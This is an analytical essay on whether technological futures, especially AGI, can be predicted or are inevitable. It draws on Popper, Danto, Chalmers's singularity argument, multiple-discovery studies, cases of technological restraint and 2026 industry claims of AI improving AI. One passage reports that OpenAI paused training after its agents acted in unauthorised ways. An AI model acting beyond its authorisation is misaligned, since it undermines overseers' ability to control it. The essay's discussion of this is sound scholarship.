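Popper thought that astronomers' success in predicting eclipses had misled people about what can be predicted in society. In his 1948 lecture "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", he pointed out that most scientific predictions are conditional. Astronomers can give an unconditional date for an eclipse because they know the laws of motion, the positions of the sun, earth and moon, and that nothing will disturb these bodies. Popper held that long-term predictions of this kind work only for systems that are "well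 isolated, stationary, and recurrent", and modern society is not such a system.

For Popper, a law holds whenever its conditions are met. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes his example of a kind of thread that always breaks under more than one pound. A two-pound weight will break such a thread today or in a thousand years. A trend, by contrast, is a fact about what happened over one period, and it continues only while the conditions behind it last.

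The clock speed of computer chips is an example. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, ran at less than one megahertz, and by 2004 its chips reached 3.8 gigahertz, about five thousand times faster. The heat a chip gives off depends on its clock speed and on the square of its voltage. As transistors shrank, engineers could keep lowering the voltage and so raise the speed without overheating the chip. In the early 2000s they could no longer lower the voltage much, and clock speeds have less than doubled in the two decades since. The physical law relating heat, voltage and speed held throughout, but the trend also depended on falling voltage, a condition that few people who extrapolated it would have listed.

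Popper called the belief that trends continue regardless of conditions the central mistake of historicism. Marx had observed that the means of production, such as machines and factories, tend to accumulate. Popper replied that nobody should expect this to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He accused historicists of being unable to imagine "a change in the conditions of change", and recommended trying to imagine conditions under which a trend would disappear. Imagining such conditions is also useful to someone who expects a permanent plateau, because a long period of slow progress depends on conditions that can end.

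According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper held that neither conditional nor unconditional predictions can be based on trends. That is too strong, and he seems to have allowed more elsewhere, since he accepted that trends with known causes persist as long as the causes do. "Clock speeds will keep rising while engineers can keep lowering the voltage" is a good conditional prediction. Even an unexplained trend can be evidence for a forecast. By extrapolating from past clock speeds, someone in 1990 who knew nothing about voltages would have made a good forecast for 2000, but a bad one for 2020.

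Popper also argued that nobody could test a law of history as a whole, because history has happened only once. We can't learn that caterpillars turn into butterflies by watching a single caterpillar, however carefully. This is convincing about the whole of history, but researchers can compare the thousands of wars, epidemics and new machines within it. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example of Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of how societies change and tests them against historical data. Turchin makes no unconditional claims about the future, which he calls "prophecy", much as Popper did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a 1980 reply by Richard Hudelson, who argued that Popper never showed that laws of social development are impossible or unknowable. Hudelson has a point, because showing that a trend isn't a law doesn't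 rule out other laws.

### The argument from future knowledge

In the preface to his 1957 book Popper admitted that his earlier arguments had shown only that historicism was a poor method. He now claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons", in five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
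3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that does for history what theoretical physics does for nature.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

McDonough illustrates the first three steps with Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus could not have known how much farmers and scientists would later learn about producing food. His error was to underestimate future discovery, so Popper's argument counts against predictions of limits as well as predictions of utopia.

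The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Popper found it convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows, we can't know today what we will only know tomorrow. Someone who had understood in 1957 exactly how the internet would work would already have invented much of it. Popper later offered a formal proof, published in *The Open Universe* (1982), that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. To predict a result, it would have to do the work that leads to it, and Popper argued that it could not finish before the result arrived. He applied the same reasoning to a society of predictors. A faster observer outside the society might foresee its discoveries, but once the observer reported them, the society would already have them.

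This rules out knowing the full content of a discovery in advance, but people often know something less than that, which can still be useful. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune close to that position. Le Verrier had therefore predicted much of what Galle would discover. Popper, who thought that all scientific knowledge is conjectural, could reply that the hypothesis was already part of the knowledge of 1846. But physicists can also predict that they will learn something without knowing what. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, they were confident that it would show whether the Higgs boson existed, but did not know which answer they would get.

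The semiconductor industry made forecasts of this kind for years. Its joint roadmap listed the features chips would need up to fifteen years ahead and marked in red the ones that nobody yet knew how to manufacture. Engineers solved some of those problems roughly on time, but others took much longer. The industry had expected to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light in the mid-2000s, but the method reached mass production only around 2019. So people can estimate how fast familiar kinds of problems get solved without knowing the solutions. An insurer similarly estimates how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones, though the insurer's estimates are much more reliable.

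Such an estimate needs a record of similar problems and some reason to think that a solution exists. An alchemist could not have used the history of metalworking to estimate when chemistry would turn lead into gold, because chemistry cannot do this. Even a forecaster who correctly expects a discovery may be unable to predict its consequences. For example, someone might correctly predict that a machine will be able to do scientific research by 2035 without knowing whether it will run on a laptop or need its own power station. That detail is part of the content of the discovery, and it will greatly affect who owns the machine and what they do with it.

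Popper's third step also goes further than the first two justify. Everyone who will be over sixty in 2080 has already been born, so demographers can put an upper limit on their number whatever scientists discover. Mises Wire, a publication of the libertarian Mises Institute, makes the more general objection that Popper's argument still allows some knowledge of the future. Popper conceded in the same preface that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. He also wrote that economists can still test theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions.

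In a 1978 paper in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, "Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?", the philosopher Peter Urbach answered that none is. His verdict on the argument from knowledge is fair if "valid" means that the premises guarantee a conclusion about the whole of history. The argument's first premise is also awkward, because it rests on a long-range forecast from a trend. Popper's conclusion about the future requires knowledge to keep influencing history, and he thought this extremely likely because it had done so in the past.

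Popper's argument still holds in a weaker form, however. It requires only that discoveries might keep changing history, because then nobody is entitled to an unconditional prediction that leaves them out. The concession about unaffected developments also barely weakens it in the case of technology, since new technology consists largely of new knowledge. The weaker argument counts against prophecy about technology, but not against assigning probabilities to outcomes.

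McDonough thinks Popper's argument works against Marx, who claimed to be doing science, but not against Spengler, who claimed an intuitive feeling for the destiny of cultures. This is logically correct, because Popper's second premise covers only rational and scientific methods. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who predicts the future of technology by intuition. But that person can't then cite a chart as evidence, and gives others no way to tell a good intuition from a bad one.

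### Describing the present from its future

The philosopher Arthur Danto reached a similar conclusion by looking at how historians write. In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) he imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens, including what people are thinking, and instantly writes it all down. In 1618 the chronicler could record every detail of the revolt in Bohemia, but could not write that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that sentence describes the events of 1618 by reference to a war that lasted until 1648. Danto called such sentences narrative sentences.

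Historians rely on narrative sentences, which describe an event by reference to a later one, and can properly do so once the later event has happened. Danto objected to philosophers who treat the whole of history as a story and tell us which chapter we are in. Nobody can know that the present is the second-to-last chapter without knowing the last. "This chatbot is an early form of AGI" and "this is the peak of the AI boom" are narrative sentences about the present. Either may turn out to be true, but nobody can confirm it by observation today.

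Doctors can recognise the first sign of a disease before the disease has developed because they have followed other patients with the same sign to the end. We have no other histories to follow, which is Popper's point about the caterpillar. For smaller processes, such as the spread of a new product, there are other cases to compare, so calling something an early stage can be a reasonable forecast.

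In essays collected as *Futures Past* (1979), the historian Reinhart Koselleck contrasted prophecy with the political prognosis that European courts developed in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, which made no claim to see the end. A minister who wanted to foresee a war had a limited number of rulers to consider. He could estimate the size of their armies, how much money they had and roughly how long they would live. He then judged which of a limited set of possible events were more probable.

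Koselleck noticed that prophecy and prognosis fail differently. When the world did not end on the day a prophet had named, believers could conclude that the end was still to come, and the next prophet could reuse the prophecy with a new date. A mistaken prognosis about the Spanish succession was useless once the succession was settled, because it applied only to those circumstances. He thought eighteenth-century philosophers of progress had mixed the two, calculating like ministers while expecting something like salvation. This agrees with Löwith's account of them, though Koselleck was more interested in how people used their predictions than in where the ideas came from.

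Prognosis draws its list of possibilities from known rulers and armies, so the list has no entry for a discovery that nobody has thought of, a weakness Popper would have recognised. A careful forecaster can add an entry for "something else" and give it a probability, but has little basis for choosing the number.

### The intelligence explosion: prophecy or conditional prediction?

I. J. Good wrote that once an ultraintelligent machine existed, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His claim sounds like prophecy, even though it depends on somebody building the machine. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's reasoning so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step they rejected.

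By "AI" Chalmers means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

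Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these spans to be cautious, since most advocates of the singularity expect it much sooner.

Chalmers supports his first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have it, should be able to do so faster. These arguments don't require anybody to know in advance how AI will work, so Popper's second premise is no objection to them. Engineers also have the brain as an example showing that what they want to make is possible, which the alchemists lacked. The argument from evolution is the weaker of the two. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that our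 own case is little evidence of how likely evolution is to produce intelligence, a difficulty that Conway Morris's claim about intelligence also faces. Chalmers later agreed to give the argument a secondary role.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how people make the first AI. Some methods of producing intelligence are hard to improve. Chalmers observes that with the standard method, biological reproduction, having better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Beyond a certain point, simulating a brain more accurately wouldn't make it more intelligent either. A system that learns from data is different, because engineers can usually improve the learning method or extend the training. Companies now build their most capable systems this way and replace them with better ones every few months. This gives the second premise some support, if the first AI is built the same way.

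Chalmers regards the assumption behind the third premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis, as the crucial one. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, and AI++ requires a hundredfold increase, the machines would reach it in 49 generations, since 1.1 to the 49th power is a little over 100. Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10 percent leads to a gain of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain then never exceeds about 21 percent, however many generations there are. Both sequences begin with the same 10 percent gain, so an observer could not tell from the first step which one was under way.

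His evidence for proportionality is thin. He notes that Alan Turing, who designed a computer, had only fairly slightly more ability than an average person, who designed nothing of importance. But Turing worked with ideas and colleagues that most people never had, and one famous success is a poor measure of a general relation.

Chalmers answered 26 commentaries in a second article, also titled *The Singularity*. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that a series of shrinking improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require each improvement to be at least a fixed size. This fixes the logic but leaves open whether machines could keep making improvements of that size, and he acknowledged that he had no knockdown argument. He was a little disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected his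 whole case might depend on it.

In the same article he repeats a parody that a teacher suggested at one of his talks. In the parody, a superteacher is trained to be better than any existing teacher at every part of teaching. Training teachers is part of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, since a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the pupils' brains have limits. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't make Good's argument convincing. An advocate has to explain what is different about machines, for instance that designers can give them more memory.

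### What "absent defeaters" leaves out

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and reviewed the talk for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He took "absent defeaters" to mean without any possible obstacle. If that were the meaning, the conclusion would be almost trivial, since it would amount to the claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

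Chalmers's published definition is narrower. A defeater is something that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they already have to create other intelligent systems. It can be situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or motivational, meaning that people or machines could take the next step but don't want to, or that somebody stops them. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. Diminishing returns are not a defeater under this definition. If well-funded machines tried hard to build better successors and repeatedly failed, the third premise would be false, and Chalmers could not use the defeater clause to defend it.

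So the argument is a conditional prediction, and evidence could in principle count against it. It is hard to test because its time limit is measured in centuries and because it is unclear whether the clause covers a lack of resources. Chalmers accepts in a footnote that such a lack could count either as an unfavourable circumstance or as a sign that the ability was never there. If progress stopped because each new generation needed ten times as many chips as the last, one person could call this a shortage and keep the argument, while another could call it diminishing returns and reject it. Anyone who wants to use the argument as a prediction should decide beforehand how to classify such a case.

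The clause "absent defeaters" also isolates the process from outside disturbance, as empty space isolates the solar system, but only by stipulation. To predict what will actually happen, a forecaster needs to know how likely defeaters are, and Chalmers says that considerations internal to artificial intelligence can't rule them out. Prinz (2013) therefore describes the conclusion as likely but not quite inevitable. Chalmers did give a rough forecast for the first step alone, human-level AI. He would be surprised to see it within three decades (before 2040), but put its probability before 2100 at somewhere over one half.

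### Claims of 2026 that AI is improving AI

By 2026 AI companies were reporting that their systems were doing much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had produced over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities.

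An intern working under human direction is not AI+, so these reports don't directly test Chalmers's third premise. They fit better with a possibility he mentions briefly, in which the process starts with machines below human level that are good enough at improving themselves. He thought it wasn't obvious that such machines would exist. The 2026 reports make them more plausible, but a machine that speeds up the work of the people it works with may still be unable to keep the process going without them.

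The figures come from companies with an interest in the result, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful OpenAI agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Outside evidence is more mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a limit, but they suggest that agents can write a large share of the code without doing a large share of the research.

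A similar gap appears in ordinary software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). If AI research works the same way, a large gain in programming would produce a much smaller gain in the next AI system, which would be a case of diminishing returns. The comparison is loose, because a laboratory may be better than the average firm at turning code into results.

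One could also look for an explosion in the systems' overall abilities. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index, and in a September 2026 analysis it found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. If machines were already greatly speeding up their own development, one might expect the score to rise faster and faster. But Chalmers warned that the argument depends on how one measures intelligence, because a quantity that explodes on one scale may rise in a straight line on a logarithmic one. Nobody knows how many points on Epoch's index correspond to a fixed proportional gain in the ability to design AI, so the steady rise is only weak evidence against an explosion.

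Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". If he meant that AI systems now help to build AI systems, the claim can be confirmed from the companies' records. But if he meant that an intelligence explosion has begun, his claim is what Danto called a narrative sentence, because its truth depends on later generations of machines.

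That September, OpenAI also provided a small example of a motivational defeater when it paused the training of its most capable models because its agents had behaved in ways it had not authorised. It said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. A delay of weeks or months makes no difference to a prediction whose time limit is measured in centuries. A pause would defeat the argument only if it lasted and included everyone else able to take the next step.

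## Inevitability: would it happen whatever people did?

People who call AGI inevitable may mean that it is very likely, or that nothing anybody does would stop it. The first doesn't imply the second. Sydney will almost certainly hold fireworks next New Year's Eve, but the city could cancel them with a single decision. An outcome is inevitable to the extent that it would still happen if people behaved differently.

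How robust a prediction is to changes in people's behaviour depends on which changes are considered. Suppose a technology has a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2060 if nobody interferes, 85 percent if one country bans it, and 20 percent if every country able to make it bans it. The claim "we can't stop it" is then roughly right if "we" means one country, but wrong if it means all the countries able to make the technology.

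People can also claim inevitability for four things: that a technology comes at all, when it comes, what form it takes and what effects it has. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938, and physicists in several countries repeated the result within weeks, so someone else would very likely have found fission by 1950. The date of the first bomb depended much more on choices, because the United States spent about two billion dollars during a war to have one by 1945. Choices also affected the form of the technology. Most power reactors use ordinary water as a coolant, partly because the US Navy had picked that design for its submarines. The effects have differed between countries. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from fission, while Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 after a referendum.

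### Determinism and competition

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along its own path and shapes society. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a version of it in a 1967 essay, "Do Machines Make History?" He started from Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner asked whether the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill, and whether it had to lead to industrial capitalism.

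Heilbroner thought the order of inventions was largely fixed. Different people often make the same invention at about the same time, they rarely make one far more advanced than earlier ones, and experts can often foresee roughly what is coming. He explained this by the limits on what a society knows and on what its industries can make. Nobody could build an efficient steam engine, for example, until metalworkers could bore an accurate cylinder. But a fixed order doesn't guarantee that the next invention will be made. Even though locomotives had to come after steam engines, people could have built steam engines without going on to build locomotives.

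Heilbroner was more cautious about whether technology determines society. He argued that a technology requires a certain kind of workforce and a certain way of organising work, but also that societies decide how much inventing to encourage. He concluded that determinism applied to only one period, which he called "high capitalism and low socialism", when markets had unleashed technical change but the institutions for guiding it were still rudimentary. On his account, then, technology drives history only while people lack such institutions, which they can build.

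In a 2015 paper, the political scientist Allan Dafoe observed that critics mostly used the term "technological determinism" to dismiss claims without examining them. He proposed a mechanism that would make determinism defensible. Societies try out many technologies and forms of organisation. Those that bring wealth or military strength spread, because rivals either adopt them or lose to societies that have. Nobody has to want the overall result, just as no animal has to want its species to evolve. Dafoe thought this also explained why historians disagree. Those who study one machine find engineers and managers arguing over every part of it, while those who study several centuries find that competition has removed most of the alternatives.

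Japan's history shows how much the adoption of military technology depends on competition. After the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country around 1600, they restricted gun-making and cut off most foreign trade. With no serious rival, they could neglect military technology for two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy. Selection of this kind needs rivals and a technology that helps those who have it and harms those who don't. It works faster on companies, which often go bankrupt, than on countries, few of which have disappeared through conquest since 1945. Vinge's claim that a ban on automation merely lets somebody else get there first relies on the same mechanism, so it requires the same conditions.

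The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a broader claim, the technological completion conjecture, in "The Future of Humanity" (2009). It holds that unless efforts to develop science and technology effectively stop, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom pointed out that this could be false if a technology were physically possible but too hard to develop however long people tried, or if people never developed it even though research in general continued.

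The conjecture covers only whether a capability arrives, not when or through which machines. Because it has no time limit, no delay can refute it. It is also conditional on development not ceasing altogether. A permanent ban on AI research would still meet that condition, so if the ban succeeded while other science continued, the conjecture would be false. Bostrom himself thought timing mattered a great deal. In 2002 he had argued for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection comes first.

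### Inventions made more than once

The main evidence for robustness is that different people have repeatedly invented the same things independently. In "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers on a telephone with the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that every generation has enough able people, and that what they invent depends on what already exists in their culture.

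The sociologist Robert Merton, working with Elinor Barber, studied 264 multiple discoveries and reported the counts in 1961. In 179 cases two people had made the same discovery, in 51 cases three people had, and in two cases nine people had. Merton concluded that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought that when only one person makes a discovery, it is usually because publication stops others who were working on it from continuing.

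Chance can also produce a pattern like Merton's. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, one hand reaches for each apple, and the chance that exactly *k* hands reach for a given apple is about e⁻¹/*k*!.

| People who find the same one | Price's apples | Merton's discoveries |
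|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

The two columns agree well up to four. The excess at five or more presumably comes from discoveries that many people wanted or that were easy to make. But in Price's model, 368 apples stay on the tree, so a long list of multiple discoveries is compatible with more than a third of the possible discoveries going unmade, at least for the time being. With half as many pickers, about 607 apples would remain, and with five times as many, about 7. The model therefore supports something close to Bostrom's conjecture, because nearly every apple gets picked if people keep reaching, but when that happens depends on how many people reach.

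Price's model doesn't address what counts as the same discovery. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that Ogburn and Thomas had grouped different inventions under one name. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany, for example, developed jet engines of different designs in the 1930s. Almost any invention has several inventors if it is described loosely enough, but only one if it is described exactly enough. The evidence therefore supports the claim that some version of a technology will arrive more strongly than it supports claims about its form. A prediction of "a machine that can do most intellectual work" is more robust than the much more exact prediction of "a language model that an American company trains on text from the internet".

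Some of the discoveries on such lists weren't fully independent either. Joseph Priestley told Antoine Lavoisier about the gas now called oxygen over dinner in Paris in 1774. Merton found that in about a fifth of his cases of multiple discovery, the discoveries came within a year of each other. In about a third, they were ten years or more apart, which left plenty of time for news of the first to spread.

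Even independent inventors usually live in similar societies. Bell and Gray had both been working on ways to send several telegraph messages at once over one wire, in a country with patents, investors and a large telegraph industry. If Bell had died in 1875, Gray or somebody else would probably have produced a telephone soon afterwards. But we can infer little from that about what would have happened if the government had banned private telegraphy. Simultaneous invention shows that a technology doesn't depend on a particular inventor, but not that it would arrive whatever people did.

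### Technologies that people delayed or gave up

Technologies that people could have developed but didn't are evidence against inevitability. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, listed many of them in a 2022 essay, "Let's think about slowing down AI". They include nuclear power, gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population), geoengineering, human cloning and the genetic modification of people. US regulators also prohibited certain vaccines against group A streptococcus from the late 1970s until the mid-2000s, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. AI Impacts later studied what it called "resisted technological temptations", such as vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

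Human cloning may be the clearest case. Researchers in Scotland cloned a sheep in 1996, and a Chinese team cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned child. Grace found human genetic modification especially striking, because countries have mostly held back without a treaty, even though a country that went ahead might gain an advantage.

People who consider technology unstoppable have several replies. Grace's cases are a selection, since she was looking for examples of restraint. Many of the technologies also offered only a modest advantage. A country with cloned citizens would have no obvious edge over its neighbours, whereas AGI might bring enormous wealth and military power. Restraint was less reliable where the advantage looked large. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

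Another objection is that a technology nobody has used for fifty years may only have been delayed, not prevented. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. Most of this work resumed under official guidelines within about two years, and by 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

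Whether a restraint on a technology eventually fails depends on how the risk of somebody breaking it changes over time. If the risk is 10 percent in every decade, the chance that the restraint has held after three centuries is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risk instead halves each decade, to 5 percent in the second and 2.5 percent in the third, because inspectors get better or people lose interest, the chance that the restraint holds forever is about 81 percent. People who say that somebody will do it eventually are assuming that the temptation will stay as strong, and the restraint as weak, as they are now.

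The temptation to pursue a technology does sometimes fade. Passenger airships disappeared after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, and there was little reason to bring them back because aeroplanes were carrying passengers across the Atlantic two years later. Even a temporary delay refutes a claim about when a technology would arrive, and it can change the technology's effects if people use the time to prepare.

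### Predictions that change what they predict

A claim that something is inevitable can also affect whether it happens. Merton called a belief self-fulfilling if it starts out false and leads people to act in ways that make it true. In a 1948 essay he described a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail and all withdraw their money. Popper had noticed the same problem and named it the Oedipus effect, after the prophecy that led Oedipus's father to abandon him as a baby and so helped bring about the father's death.

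People can also respond to a prediction in ways that make it false. Merton pointed out in 1936 that by spreading Marx's prediction that workers would grow poorer, socialists encouraged workers to form unions, which slowed the process. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, and only nine countries have such weapons today. The fear Kennedy expressed was probably one cause among several.

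Such reactions make forecasting harder, but a forecaster can allow for them. Let *p* be the probability that the forecaster announces and *f*(*p*) the chance that the event happens once people have heard it. The forecast is correct if *f*(*p*) = *p*. Suppose *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, so that belief in the event makes it more likely. Announcing 90 percent makes the real chance 74 percent, announcing 10 percent makes it 26 percent, and only announcing 50 percent is accurate. With a bank run, two different forecasts can both be accurate, because the bank survives if everyone expects it to survive and fails if everyone expects it to fail. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast generally exists as long as people's reactions change smoothly with the announced figure.

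The best-known case in technology is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 revised this to every two years. The sociologists of technology Harro van Lente and Arie Rip argued in 1998 that the prediction had become a target around which the industry organised. Equipment makers had to have the next generation ready on schedule because chip designers were planning for it, and designers who planned for less would fall behind competitors. Moore said in 1996 that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

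If van Lente and Rip are right, the smoothness of the curve is evidence of coordination among companies. The curve is still a sound basis for a forecast as long as the companies keep coordinating. But shared expectations can't produce something that physics prevents. Intel also expected clock speeds to keep rising and spoke of reaching ten gigahertz, but in 2004 it cancelled a four-gigahertz Pentium.

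Critics of the AI industry make a similar argument about AGI. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O’Sullivan describes "the manufacture of inevitability". He thinks that repeated predictions attract investors and researchers, which leaves other kinds of AI research short of money and reduces the alternatives until the prediction comes true. In 2026, Prospect magazine published a similar complaint about a story that presents technical advance as a law of nature. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that AGI suits this process because it is vague. A company that promises AGI can change what it means by the term, which it couldn't do if it had promised artificial insulin.

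Expectations have clearly attracted money. Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. But the largest part of the roughly $13 billion that O'Sullivan mentions followed in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, so investors were responding to results as well as predictions. O'Sullivan also complains that researchers have been saying since the middle of the last century that human-level AI is a couple of decades away. If so, the prediction was not self-fulfilling for most of that time. Money could speed up the work only once there was a method that improved with more funding. Belsunces Gonçalves' paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much investment the predictions caused.

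Pessimistic predictions can also be self-fulfilling. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that AI research had achieved little and was unlikely to achieve much more. The government's research council cut funding for AI research, and the field achieved little in Britain for the next several years.

### Two essays by chief executives

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, examined how company leaders make AGI look inevitable. The paper compares two essays from the autumn of 2024: *The Intelligence Age*, by Sam Altman of OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Barkett read both closely, looking at what each author included, left out and took for granted, and found four moves in common:

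- "Self-exemption": the author disowns the role of prophet and then prophesies.
- "Teleological naturalization": the author presents AGI as the next stage of a long historical process, so that decisions by particular companies look like the working of history.
- "Qualified acknowledgment": the author admits a risk, and the admission changes nothing in the optimistic argument.
- "Implicit indispensability": the company appears essential to the future without appearing as a business.

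Barkett argues that competitors have good reason to sound different, so their similarity probably comes from the position both companies occupy. Two essays aren't enough to establish this. Both companies also needed billions of dollars from investors, which is reason enough for each leader to describe an enormous opportunity. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may explain part of the similarity. A comparison with leaders in a different position, such as the heads of companies that sell narrow AI tools, would help test the argument. The study also didn't examine readers, so it doesn't show whether the essays convinced anyone that AGI was inevitable.

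Altman's essay supports the charge of teleological naturalization fairly well. He goes from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to an Intelligence Age, a sequence that Condorcet would have recognised. Barkett emphasises three words, "deep learning worked", which make success sound like a fact of nature. But Altman also gave a longer version, quoted in Lockwood's *The Intelligence Age*, that includes a choice: deep learning worked, improved predictably with scale, "and we dedicated increasing resources to it". He was also unsure of the date. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"*, he thought superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away but admitted that it could take longer.

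Barkett's reading of Amodei is less accurate. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote about "when (or if)" powerful AI would arrive, then assumed its arrival to discuss the following five to ten years, so most of the essay is a conditional prediction. The essay does contain the teleological passage that Barkett quotes, but the passage is about democracy and the rule of law. Amodei wrote that this was "where humanity was already headed", as a statistical tendency if not inevitably, and that AI could get us there sooner. He presented an "eternal 1991" as an optimistic possibility, shortly after writing that the triumph of liberal democracy was "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Barkett takes the phrase as a claim that democracy will triumph permanently.

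Barkett distinguishes self-exemption from ordinary caution by whether the caveats narrow the claims that follow. By that test, some of Amodei's caveats are genuine. He argued that experiments and hardware take time, so he rejected an overnight singularity and was very sceptical that biology could advance a hundred years in one year. Barkett also reports that Amodei's essay mentions Anthropic only twice, but it does so at least four times, which slightly weakens the claim that the company stays in the background.

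Barkett's charge better fits Amodei's next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Amodei again warned against prophetic talk, calling the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief" and adding that prophecies of salvation are unhelpful for much the same reasons. Yet he also described humanity's passage into an age of powerful AI as "turbulent and inevitable", and wrote that the creation of such AI "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor".

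Amodei held that the arrival of AI was inevitable but its effects were not, which is a consistent position. He argued that AI would arrive because the recipe is simple and because others would continue if any one company or country stopped. The recipe looks simple now that people have found it, but in the decades after 1947 nobody could have identified the transistor as the step that made AI inevitable, and researchers spent much of that time on other approaches. The argument from competition is stronger, though events later in 2026 gave some reason to question it.

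### Trying to slow down in 2026

In January Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody could enforce an agreement with them. He thought the most one could do was deny those countries chips for a few years and use the lead to work more carefully. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, took this as a commitment to race because others would go ahead regardless.

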